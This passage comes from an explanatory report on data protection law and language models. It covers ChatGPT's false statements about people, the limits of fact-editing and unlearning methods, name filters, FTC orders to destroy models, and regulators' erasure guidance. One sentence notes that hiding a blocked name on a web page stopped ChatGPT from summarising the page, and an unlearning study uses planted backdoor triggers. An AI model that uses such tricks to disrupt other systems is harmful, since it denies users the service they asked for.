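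The likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", which makes the test very strict. Suppose a dataset mentions 50 million people and an attacker could extract facts about one in a million of them. That leaves 50 people, so the model isn't anonymous, however low the average risk. If the test is read literally, almost any general chatbot would fail it, because it can answer questions about politicians and athletes from its training data. But a model that fails because it can state the chancellor's birthday may hold nothing about Keller, and the opinion doesn't explain how she could find out whether it does.

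For corrections, the opinion's test matters less than its remark that personal data obtained from a model can be "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)". A company therefore can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that a false statement about Keller was only a guess.

California's legislature settled by statute whether a model can hold personal information. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law so that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This wording avoids any dispute about storage because it depends only on what a system can output. But the resulting rights are narrower than Europe's. The law excludes much publicly available information, which makes up a large part of what developers collect from the web, and it requires only commercially reasonable efforts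 to correct errors.

In Europe, an attempt to change the definition of personal data has so far failed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under its new definition, information would not necessarily be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A firm running someone else's model might then have argued that only a skilled attacker, not the firm, could extract anything from it. A draft circulated among member states in February 2026 removed the change, according to the IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The position that governments adopted in the Council of the EU on 21 October also keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating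 stance*.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament's position in February in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and negotiations between the institutions start only after that. The Council also wants to let companies train on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", with a right for people to object. noyb, a Vienna data protection campaign group, protests in *AI* (2026) that this clause is a "digital expropriation" and would put almost no limits on AI companies. The clause concerns permission to train, so it would not settle whether the resulting weights hold personal data or what a company must do when its model makes an error about someone.

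### What the accuracy rules require

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which it is used. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement. People normally use their right of access under Article 15 first, because they can't ask for the correction of data they have never seen.

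Difficulties can arise as soon as someone asks to see their data. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used to train any model, and later complained to the Dutch data protection authority. The case went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data is not linked to identities or indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but found no trace of the complainant's. OpenAI admitted that such a search would miss other mentions of the person, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs.

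Even the training dataset, the part of the process that most resembles a database, has no field recording which person a text is about. Searching it by name for one particular Maria Keller would also return pages about other women with that name, and would miss a page that calls her only "the tax adviser from Graz".

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

noyb has brought two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recounts. Blocking the complainant's name would also have hidden everything ChatGPT got right.

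The second complaint is far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. No such crime had happened, but the answer was right that Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it produces accurate results about him.

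ChatGPT no longer repeats the false story when asked about Holmen. heise online reports that noyb attributes this change to ChatGPT's newer ability to search the web, and suspects that the data behind the story is still in the models.

| Proceeding | Started | What it concerns | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch access complaint | October 2023 | Copy of personal data used in training | Settled, May 2025 |
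| Birth-date complaint | April 2024, Austria | Accuracy and access | With the Irish authority; still pending around December 2025 |
| Holmen complaint | March 2025, Norway | Accuracy | With the Irish authority; still pending in late November 2026 |
| Italian fine of €15 million | November 2024 | Legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, a data breach | Annulled, March 2026 |

noyb's public log *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that in September 2024 the Austrian authority declined sole responsibility for the birth-date complaint. noyb's public log for the Holmen case lists the Irish authority as lead by June 2025, and the log of November 2026 has no later entries.

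The Italian authority had moved faster, temporarily banning ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifting the ban in April on conditions. One condition was a tool that let people have false statements about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, have their data erased. The authority later fined OpenAI for violations other than inaccuracy. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining those violations. The court's reason was that Ireland had become the competent authority on 15 February 2024, when it formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's only European establishment. The court treated OpenAI's nine other objections as no longer relevant.

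That was the only final GDPR decision against the launch of a generative AI service. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, worry that Ireland may also lack jurisdiction over what OpenAI did before that date. As of June 2026, the Italian authority could still appeal. So no European ruling has settled what Article 16 requires when the error comes from a model's weights.

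### Why there may be nothing to correct

If the shop's database from the first section wrongly gives Keller's birthday as 4 May, an employee can find the field and correct it. A language model may give the same wrong date without storing it anywhere. After the words "Maria Keller was born on", the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 100%, even if the weights contain nothing about her birthday. In that case, the model spreads the probability over many plausible dates, and the one it outputs looks just like a date learned in training.

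For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only memorise it, and a single mention is seldom enough. The researchers showed mathematically that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model after only its first round of training should invent answers for at least about a fifth of all birthdays. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know, but most tests of language models reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

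*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism behind invented answers about people in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features makes the model decline to answer by default, and other features, active for familiar names, switch this refusal off. When the Anthropic researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for a person the model didn't know, it invented an answer. The same may happen without intervention when a name is just familiar enough to activate those features.

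Something like this may have happened to Holmen, though nobody outside OpenAI can check. The true details suggest that the training data contained something about him. The model could have produced the rest by generating text one token at a time, without any stored statement that he was a murderer. Once the answer included "a tragic event", a crime, a trial and a sentence were likely continuations.

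Other errors start from a real link between a person and an event but get the person's role wrong. For example, heise online notes that ChatGPT also accused a German court reporter of crimes he had only written about. A model can also repeat an error it memorised from a web page. In that case, at least, the weights hold a false statement that an engineer could try to overwrite.

If a model invents a person's birthday, the developer can either teach it the true date, which puts personal data into the weights that they may not have contained before, or teach it to say that it doesn't know.

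### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Researchers have tried to overwrite single facts since about 2020. The best-known early method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave it the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", and it correctly answered "Seattle". Then they scrambled the numbers representing "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave that answer. Finally, they restored the original activations one position and one layer at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back.

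ROME changes a feed-forward layer there. As Geva and colleagues had shown, such a layer works somewhat like a set of keys and values. The editing procedure has four steps:

1. Run the name through the model in several sentences and average the activations that enter the chosen part of the layer. This gives the key, *k*.
2. Search for a value, *v*, that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it.
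3. Estimate from a large sample of ordinary text which other keys the layer has to handle.
4. Change the layer's table of weights, *W*, so that *k* now produces *v* and the other keys produce nearly what they did before.

The last step uses this formula:

new *W* = old *W* + (*v* − old *W* × *k*) × *u*ᵀ

The bracket is the change the engineer wants in the output for *k*. The output for any other key changes by the bracket times the product of the list of numbers *u* and that key. For *k* itself, this product must be 1.

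Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and Keller's key is (1, 0) while her neighbour's is (0.6, 0.8). Choosing *u* = (1, 0) gives Keller the full change but also gives her neighbour 60% of it. With *u* = (1, −0.75), Keller still gets the full change, and the neighbour gets 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, but a third person with the key (0, 1) now gets −75%. In two dimensions, no *u* can change Keller's output and leave both of the others unchanged. ROME picks the *u* that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least on average. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it is also used for far more names and facts than it has dimensions.

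A year later, the same group's MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer) spread the changes over several layers and inserted 10,000 facts at once into models with 6 and 20 billion weights. OpenAI's claim that it could not correct a date would have been hard to defend if MEMIT had worked as well as it first seemed to.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers where the tracing method located a fact with the layers where edits worked best, and found almost no relation between them. An edit can succeed in a layer that seemed to have little to do with the fact, which suggests that it may override the old answer without removing whatever produced it.

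*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. If Keller changes jobs, the answers to "In which city does Keller work?" and "Who is Keller's boss?" should change too. In a database, they would change automatically if the rows refer to each other. Across 5,000 edits, the editing methods often changed the fact itself but not the facts that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

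The damage from edits also accumulates. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that models edited one fact after another with ROME or MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly. A company with millions of users would also receive corrections one after another.

### Better editing since 2025

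AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the neighbour. It restricts each change to directions that the sampled keys hardly use, like the choice of *u* that left Keller's neighbour unchanged. Adding this restriction to earlier methods improved their results by an average of 36.7%. Another method from that year, UltraEdit, handled up to a million edits. Yang and colleagues argued in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) that ordinary further training had been underrated. Earlier tests had trained the model on each new fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next. When the researchers instead went through all the facts several times in small batches, the model could learn 100,000 of them.

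How well such edits work in actual use is less certain. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that many tests fed the model the correct preceding words as it answered, so a model that got the first word wrong could still get the second right. When the researchers let models write whole answers on their own, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in the usual tests. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits, although some of the newer ones were designed for repeated editing.

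There is reason for caution about even the best methods, because Hochman and colleagues found second routes to a fact, and Elhelo and colleagues found format-specific components. An engineer might correct Keller's employer for a direct question and still get the old employer in a draft biography.

A developer can probably now change a short fact about a well-known person, such as a birthday, so that the model answers most ordinary questions about it correctly. But the developer cannot yet show that the old answer is gone for every phrasing of the question. Holmen's problem is also harder than anything in the standard tests, which mostly have one short right answer. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" can be answered acceptably or defamatorily in countless ways, and a model edited to stop calling him a murderer could still falsely call him a fraudster. For him, training the model to decline questions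 about people on whom it has little information would probably work better than editing any one fact. A developer also has to check any edit again when it replaces the model with a new one.

### Blocking a name

OpenAI's offer to block prompts in the birth-date case relies on an output filter. Many users first noticed such a filter in late November 2024, when ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT soon wrote it again. Users found several other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as convicted in a bribery case in which he had been the whistleblower. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

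Such a filter is easy to add and takes effect at once, and for someone in Holmen's position it prevents the worst outcome. But it only matches a sequence of letters, so it can't distinguish between people who share a name. If forty women are called Maria Keller and one of them complains, ChatGPT stops discussing the other thirty-nine as well, including a novelist who wants readers to find her books. People also noticed in 2024 that anyone could stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding a blocked name on it.

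A company could make the filter more precise by adding the town, profession and age of the Maria Keller who complained. The company would then hold a list of everyone who has complained, with enough detail to identify each of them. That list would be an ordinary database, and each person on it could ask to see and correct their entry.

A filter also doesn't provide the correction that Article 16 promises. The public figure in noyb's first case wanted ChatGPT to give the correct birthday, not to stop discussing the person altogether. Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that the company could come closer by keeping a table of verified corrections and adding the relevant one to the prompt whenever the person comes up, much as Article 16 lets people complete a record with a statement. This would not change the weights, so it would not satisfy a demand for erasure. But an employee could find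 and check Keller's correction in its own row of the table.

### Should such a system answer questions about people at all?

noyb's argument starts from the duty and treats the technology as the company's problem. A system that cannot produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", in the words of its 2024 complaint campaign, as quoted in AI News' *OpenAI faces complaint over fictional outputs*. OpenAI's general warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help on this view. noyb reads the warning as an admission that the model can't comply with Article 5(1)(d). The argument has considerable force. A credit agency that invented convictions for a small share of the people in its files could not defend itself with a notice at the bottom of the page, and it could not plead that its software made corrections difficult.

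The reply from proportionality relies on the wording of the same article, which requires every *reasonable* step and measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing. The UK's data protection authority likewise suggested in a 2024 consultation on generative AI that a tool for writing fiction needs less accuracy than one that people use as a source of facts. Under the GDPR's preamble, data protection is also not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including freedom of expression and information. A ban on every answer about a person would remove many correct and useful answers about living ministers, scientists and historical figures.

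Purpose is a weak defence for a general chatbot's errors, though. A task force of the EU's data protection authorities noted in May 2024 that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as facts, whatever OpenAI intends. OpenAI also can't easily present ChatGPT as a tool for writing fiction while it answers "Who is …?" questions with dates and places.

Proportionality is more useful for deciding *which* steps are reasonable, given how much harm an error does and what preventing it costs. Retraining a model because it gets one birthday wrong would cost millions, while adding a correction to the prompt would achieve most of the same benefit for almost nothing. A false murder accusation is much more harmful, and the remedy is not very expensive. The developer can train the model to decline, or to consult a source first, when someone asks about a private person. Once such a measure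 exists and works, it is hard to call it unreasonable. This reading is stricter than OpenAI's answer in the birth-date case, but it doesn't lead to the general ban that noyb's principle implies. Both complaints are now with the Irish authority, which can choose among these positions.

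## Can one person's or one author's data be deleted from a trained model?

A company that cannot correct its model's output about Maria Keller could offer to delete her data instead. Deletion doesn't require anyone to establish her real birthday or employer, but the reliable method is to train a new model without her data, which can cost millions for a large model. Cheaper methods change the existing weights, but in experiments on small networks, they often hid information without removing it.

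### What Article 17 requires

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company must erase personal data only on certain grounds, such as when it processed the data unlawfully, when the person withdraws their consent, or when the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. There are exceptions for legal obligations and some research, among other things. The company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex.

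These rules work reasonably well for a training dataset. Whether they also cover the weights depends on whether the weights hold personal data, and Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB disagree about that. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites the EDPB, the French authority CNIL and the joint conference of German authorities for the view that people can request erasure from a model as well as from its training data.

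People who accept this still disagree about how much the company must do. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue in a 2023 article, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by contrast, allows a company to refuse if retraining would be disproportionate. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a company to erase a whole model at one person's request, because the model also reflects data from thousands of others.

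The wording of the article gives each side some support. Cost appears only in its second paragraph, which concerns telling other organisations to erase data that the company has made public. The duty to erase is not qualified by cost, which favours Juliussen and colleagues. CNIL relies on the right to object, which involves weighing the person's interests against the company's. This argument is a good answer to someone who objects to lawful processing, but a weaker one if the company had no right to use the data, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure with no balancing test.

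The EU's highest court has also accepted a remedy short of deletion. In 2019 it required Google to keep certain links out of its search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the information from its underlying storage. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest legal parallel to suppressing a model's outputs. The parallel is imperfect because a search engine points to pages that other people publish, whereas a developer creates and controls its own model's weights.

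### Removing data does not control the answers

Suppose a developer retrains its model without any page about Keller. The new model would still learn from other pages what Austrian phone numbers look like, and could output hers by chance. A user might also type in her age, address and occupation and ask about her health, and the model could guess correctly from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues use examples like these to extend their Spiderman argument to personal data.

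One example from copyright is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of him, such as holiday pictures from Disney World.

A developer must also decide what counts as someone's data. If Keller asks an image company to remove her pictures, should it delete a family photo that includes her brother, or a street scene with her in the background? A narrow definition leaves some of her data in the training set, while a broad one also removes other people's data. A novelist's request is easier to start on, because the developer can search the dataset for sentences from the book. But reviews and fan sites also quote novels, and a model can learn famous passages from them, as Phi 4 probably did.

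The right remedy therefore depends on the complaint. If Keller objects that the company used her data without permission, only removing the data resolves her complaint, and it may not matter that the model can still guess things about her. If she objects that a chatbot gives out her address, an output filter may protect her better than retraining.

### Retraining in full or in parts

In full retraining, the developer deletes the relevant pages from the dataset and repeats the whole training process. The developer can save money by handling requests in batches, but it has to meet legal deadlines. California's privacy law, for instance, allows 45 days, or 90 with an extension.

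Retraining also works only as well as the search that precedes it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated 1% of the images used to train an image classifier, so that it gave a wrong answer whenever a picture contained a hidden pattern. They then retrained it after removing only a tenth of the manipulated images, as if a search had missed the rest. The pattern still caused wrong answers 76% to 100% of the time, depending on its type. Such patterns are designed to be easy to learn, so the result may exaggerate the problem for ordinary data. But a developer that finds three of thirty pages about Keller shouldn't expect retraining to remove what the model learned from the other twenty-seven.

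In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, or shards, and trains one network on each. To answer a question, the system combines the outputs of all the networks. If someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the network whose shard contained their data. The developer can also add each shard's data in stages and save a copy of the network after each stage, so that retraining can start from the last copy made before the deleted data was added.

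With 20 shards of equal size, one deletion means retraining 5% of the system. But the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses any given shard with a probability of 95%, so *n* deletions all miss it with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The average share of shards that need retraining is therefore:

share = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Random deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the system |
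|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A company that handled 50 requests one at a time would do 50 × 5%, or 250%, of the work of a full retraining. Handling them together reduces this to 92%, which is hardly better than retraining a single ordinary model. SISA is therefore most useful to a company that receives few requests and has to answer each one quickly.

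The calculation also assumes that each request concerns one item. If thirty pages mention Keller and the developer assigned them to shards at random, her request alone affects about 16 of the 20 shards. The developer could avoid this by putting all her pages in the same shard, but it would have to know before training which pages are about her. OpenAI told the Irish authority that it doesn't index its training data by person.

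Sharding has further drawbacks for large language models. If developers split Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens into 20 shards, each network would train on 750 billion tokens, and the system would have to run all 20 networks to answer a question. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers also can't add sharding later to a model like Llama 3 that was trained without it.

### Changing the existing weights

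Most unlearning methods start from the trained model and try to approximate what retraining without the data would have produced. One method, Amnesiac Machine Learning, records how the weights changed each time the data was used in training and later subtracts those changes. The result is only an approximation, as the example of Keller's page showed.

Gradient ascent needs no such records. It runs the training rule backwards on the data that the developer wants to remove:

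new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

In ordinary training, the sentence "Maria Keller works in Graz" raised the probability of "Graz" after "Maria Keller works in". With a plus sign in the formula, training on the same sentence lowers it. It is hard to know when to stop. A model that had never seen the page would still give "Graz" some probability, as it would any large Austrian city. If the developer pushes the probability far below that of Linz or Salzburg, the gap suggests that someone removed a fact about Graz. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the term over-unlearning for cases like this, in which a method erases more than retraining would have.

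The same weights also serve other purposes, so removing data can reduce a model's general performance. Grasshoff and colleagues report that the damage can grow rapidly as a company removes more data and may affect some groups of people more than others.

According to Bogen and colleagues, most methods presented as unlearning for generative models aren't designed to approximate retraining. They suppress certain content by training the model further so that it is less likely to produce that content.

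### Tests of the answers and tests of the inside

Developers usually check unlearning by examining the model's outputs. They measure whether the model is still accurate on the deleted material and whether it still performs well on everything else. They may also run a membership inference test, which uses the model's answers to estimate whether a particular item was in its training data.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared such tests with what happens inside the network. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used seven unlearning methods to remove one class. For comparison, they trained ten models from scratch without that class. They measured how similarly two networks arranged the same images internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, they retrained some of the models on five images from the deleted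 class and counted how many rounds of training it took to reach 90% accuracy on that class.

| Model | Accuracy on deleted class | Internal similarity to retrained models | Rounds needed to relearn the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
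| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | Never (0 of 3 runs) |

All four methods in the table look as good as retraining when judged by accuracy on the deleted class. But none produces a model that is internally close to the retrained models, which had similarity scores of roughly 0.78 to 0.84 with one another. SCRUB's model was even less similar to them than the original model was, though the original had been trained on the class.

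However, a low similarity score does not prove that the information is still there. The Amnesiac model had the lowest score by far but never relearned the class. SCRUB's fast recovery is also hard to interpret, because the model lost all its accuracy on the other nine classes in the process. The results for SSD and POUR-D are the most worrying, because both models relearned the class sooner than any retrained model and kept most of their accuracy on the other classes. This suggests that some of the old knowledge had survived.

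Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that no test of a model's outputs can show that information has been removed from the model. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit. If an engineer deletes the output for "3", the network will never answer "3" again, but every layer before the output stays exactly as it was. For any model that passes an output test, one can construct another that gives identical answers but also contains all the old information, connected to the output by weights of zero. This construction is artificial, and real deletion methods may remove more.

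The researchers also used 14 methods, including deletion of the output, to remove the digit 3 from small networks. Almost every method reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the digit from internal activations. A probe can partly succeed even on a network that never saw a 3, because a 3 resembles other digits. The researchers therefore used five networks retrained without 3s as the standard. No approximate method matched those networks on every probe. Some left too much information about the digit, and others removed too much.

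### Why hidden information can return

Two studies used networks small enough for researchers to see where the information was. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis, similar to the superposition Elhage and colleagues described. Removing B's direction more than doubled the average error for A, as expected if the two share space.

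They then left the compressed numbers alone and trained only the output to stop reporting B. This didn't harm A, and detection of B fell from about 0.85 to 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring only the constant added to B's output brought detection back to 0.815. When the researchers also let the part that compresses the features change during suppression, restoring that constant left detection at 0.501, though more flexible probes still found traces of B. How easily B can be restored therefore depends heavily on how deeply a method changes the network, even if the outputs look the same.

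Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, taught two-layer networks to recognise several logical rules, erased one, and then trained the networks further. When they erased the rule by gradient ascent, the pattern of weights that encoded it was almost unchanged, and further training on unrelated rules alone brought it back in 46% of runs. When they instead subtracted the weight changes associated with the rule, it came back in 83% of runs. Unrelated training never brought the rule back after distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first using only permitted data. This is probably because distillation is much closer to training a new model than to editing the old one.

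Firms often train a model further to adapt it to their own work, which can unintentionally restore suppressed knowledge. None of these four studies tested a language model, and most removed a whole category or rule, which is much more than one person's pages. But the study of language models that learned facts in sequence also found that the weights retained much of the information the models could no longer produce.

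### Models that allow exact deletion

Some simpler models do allow exact and cheap deletion. Suppose a company predicts *y* from *x* with a straight line through zero, using three customers' data: (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7). The standard formula for the slope of the line is the sum of all *x* × *y* divided by the sum of all *x*²:

- With all three customers: (2 + 6 + 21) ÷ (1 + 4 + 9) = 29 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.07
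- After the third customer's deletion: (29 − 21) ÷ (14 − 9) = 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

The second result is exactly what the company would get by starting again with two customers. The company only had to store the two sums and subtract one customer's share from each.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers on this principle. People designed the first part, a set of filters for edges and colours, before any data was used. Formulas like the one above set the rest. In all 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, subtraction gave the same model as retraining, apart from rounding errors. However, this type of classifier reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for the ordinary neural network in the same study.

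Accuracy rose to 98% when the researchers replaced the hand-designed filters with a large network that someone else had already trained, but the guarantee then covered only the data they added. A hospital could use such a system to delete a patient's records exactly, but it could not delete anything about that patient from the pretrained network.

Exact deletion can also reveal who asked for it, because the difference between the models before and after a deletion depends on the deleted records. An attacker who had both models and a list of candidate records could tell the deleted ones from the others with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

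### Can a company prove that it deleted something?

If Keller's data protection authority asks for proof, the company could let it inspect the weights and a complete training log. Even that may not be enough, according to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which shows that different datasets can lead to practically the same weights.

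This is because each training step uses the average slope of several passages. For a single weight, if a step uses Keller's page with a slope of 0.3 and another passage with a slope of −0.1, the average is 0.1. Two other passages with slopes of 0.2 and 0 have the same average, so they would change the weight by the same amount. In a real model, the averages must match closely for every weight at once, so Thudi and colleagues searched many alternative sets of training examples for the best match. They found this feasible for standard models and datasets.

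A dishonest company could therefore replace Keller's page in the log wherever it appears and keep the old model. An auditor who repeated the logged steps would arrive at nearly the same weights. The auditor could not require an exact match, because different computers round numbers slightly differently, so even an accurate log would fail.

The same finding complicates the definition of unlearning. Some researchers consider a model to have unlearned a page if its weights could have come from training without that page. By that definition, the company could claim success without changing the weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can only be defined by the procedure used, and that a company can at most prove that it carried out a particular procedure correctly. To prove this, they suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a computer ran a specified program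 on specified data.

This means a regulator would verify deletion by inspecting the developer's process rather than by searching the model for the data. The developer would have to show which data it removed and that it trained the new model only on the rest, and an auditor would have to be able to check each step.

### Destroying the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided the technical problem by ordering companies to destroy entire models. Its first well-known case concerned Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos it had promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. The Harvard JOLT Digest reports that Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold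 to businesses under another name.

The FTC's final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The company also had to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" from photos it had used without permission, as Singer and Goodyear explain in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC said it would publish that report.

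In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that they had offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected the children's data without parental permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The law firm newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the same phrase, "in whole or in part", from this settlement.

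That phrase makes the remedy workable. Nobody has to find a child's data in the weights or estimate how much it contributed, because any contribution is enough to require deletion. The company then deletes the model file, which is as easy as deleting a database. The threat of losing a model also gives other companies a reason to check their data before training.

The remedy works well for a specialised model that a company built largely from data it had no right to use. It works much less well for a general chatbot whose training data includes a few unlawfully collected pages about Keller, since every user would lose the model because of a tiny part of its data. Both companies settled, so neither case led to a contested ruling on whether the FTC could have forced them to destroy their models.

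### What a regulator accepts when retraining costs too much

CNIL has published detailed advice for the more common case, in which a company has a lawful model and receives a request from one person. The company should first try to find out whether the model holds data about that person. It may ask the person for prompts that make the model reveal the data, or test the model with its own prompts. If it still can't identify the person in the model, it may say so and need not carry out the request. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this exception could become a "dangerous loophole" if companies interpret it too broadly. The risk is greatest for someone like Keller, who may not know which prompts to try.

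If the model contains the person's data, CNIL considers retraining the most effective response. A company that still has its training data can retrain periodically to handle several requests together, and use an output filter in the meantime. If retraining would be disproportionate, the filter may be enough, provided the company shows that it is effective and that people can't get around it. Whether retraining is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure could do, and what retraining would cost.

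In one CNIL example, a public figure asks a company to erase their data from a large language model that properly informs users about what public figures do. The company may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In another, an insurer uses a model trained on real claims, and a customer discovers that it reveals how much they received. The insurer must in principle offer a solution.

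This advice is more favourable to filters than CNIL's earlier position. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (July 2024) told companies to consider retraining whenever it wasn't disproportionate, but did not offer filters as an alternative. In the 2026 version, CNIL prefers general filters that detect personal details in outputs over a list of people who have complained. Such a list can expose the people on it, much as ChatGPT users discovered which names it would not output. CNIL also warns that if unlearning methods improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

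Bogen and colleagues recommend a similar standard. They doubt that unlearning will improve significantly soon, and suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove the data and suppress related outputs. That standard seems sensible for a harmless fact about a politician, but it would be too lenient if a company could train on data it had no right to use and then cite the cost of retraining to keep the model. CNIL's examples do not directly address that case.

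Even a successful deletion may not reach every copy of a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace the copy there. If it has supplied the weights to a few known customers, CNIL expects it to send them the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. Open-weight models are much harder to recall. Grasshoff and colleagues note that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and many have adapted them or combined them with other models. When a company has made personal data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, but Meta has no practical way to contact everyone who has a copy.

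## Can a developer say which training sources produced an output?

Article 15 of the GDPR also lets Maria Keller ask where a company got her data. The shop can answer from its database if each row records the source, such as "loyalty card form, 3 March". A language model's weights contain no such record. When a chatbot correctly says that Keller works in Graz, the developer can search the training data for pages about her, but finding one does not show that the answer came from that page.

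Part of the difficulty is that "source" can mean three things:

- a training text that contains the same words as the output
- a training text that changed the weights so that the output became more likely
- a document that supports what the output claims

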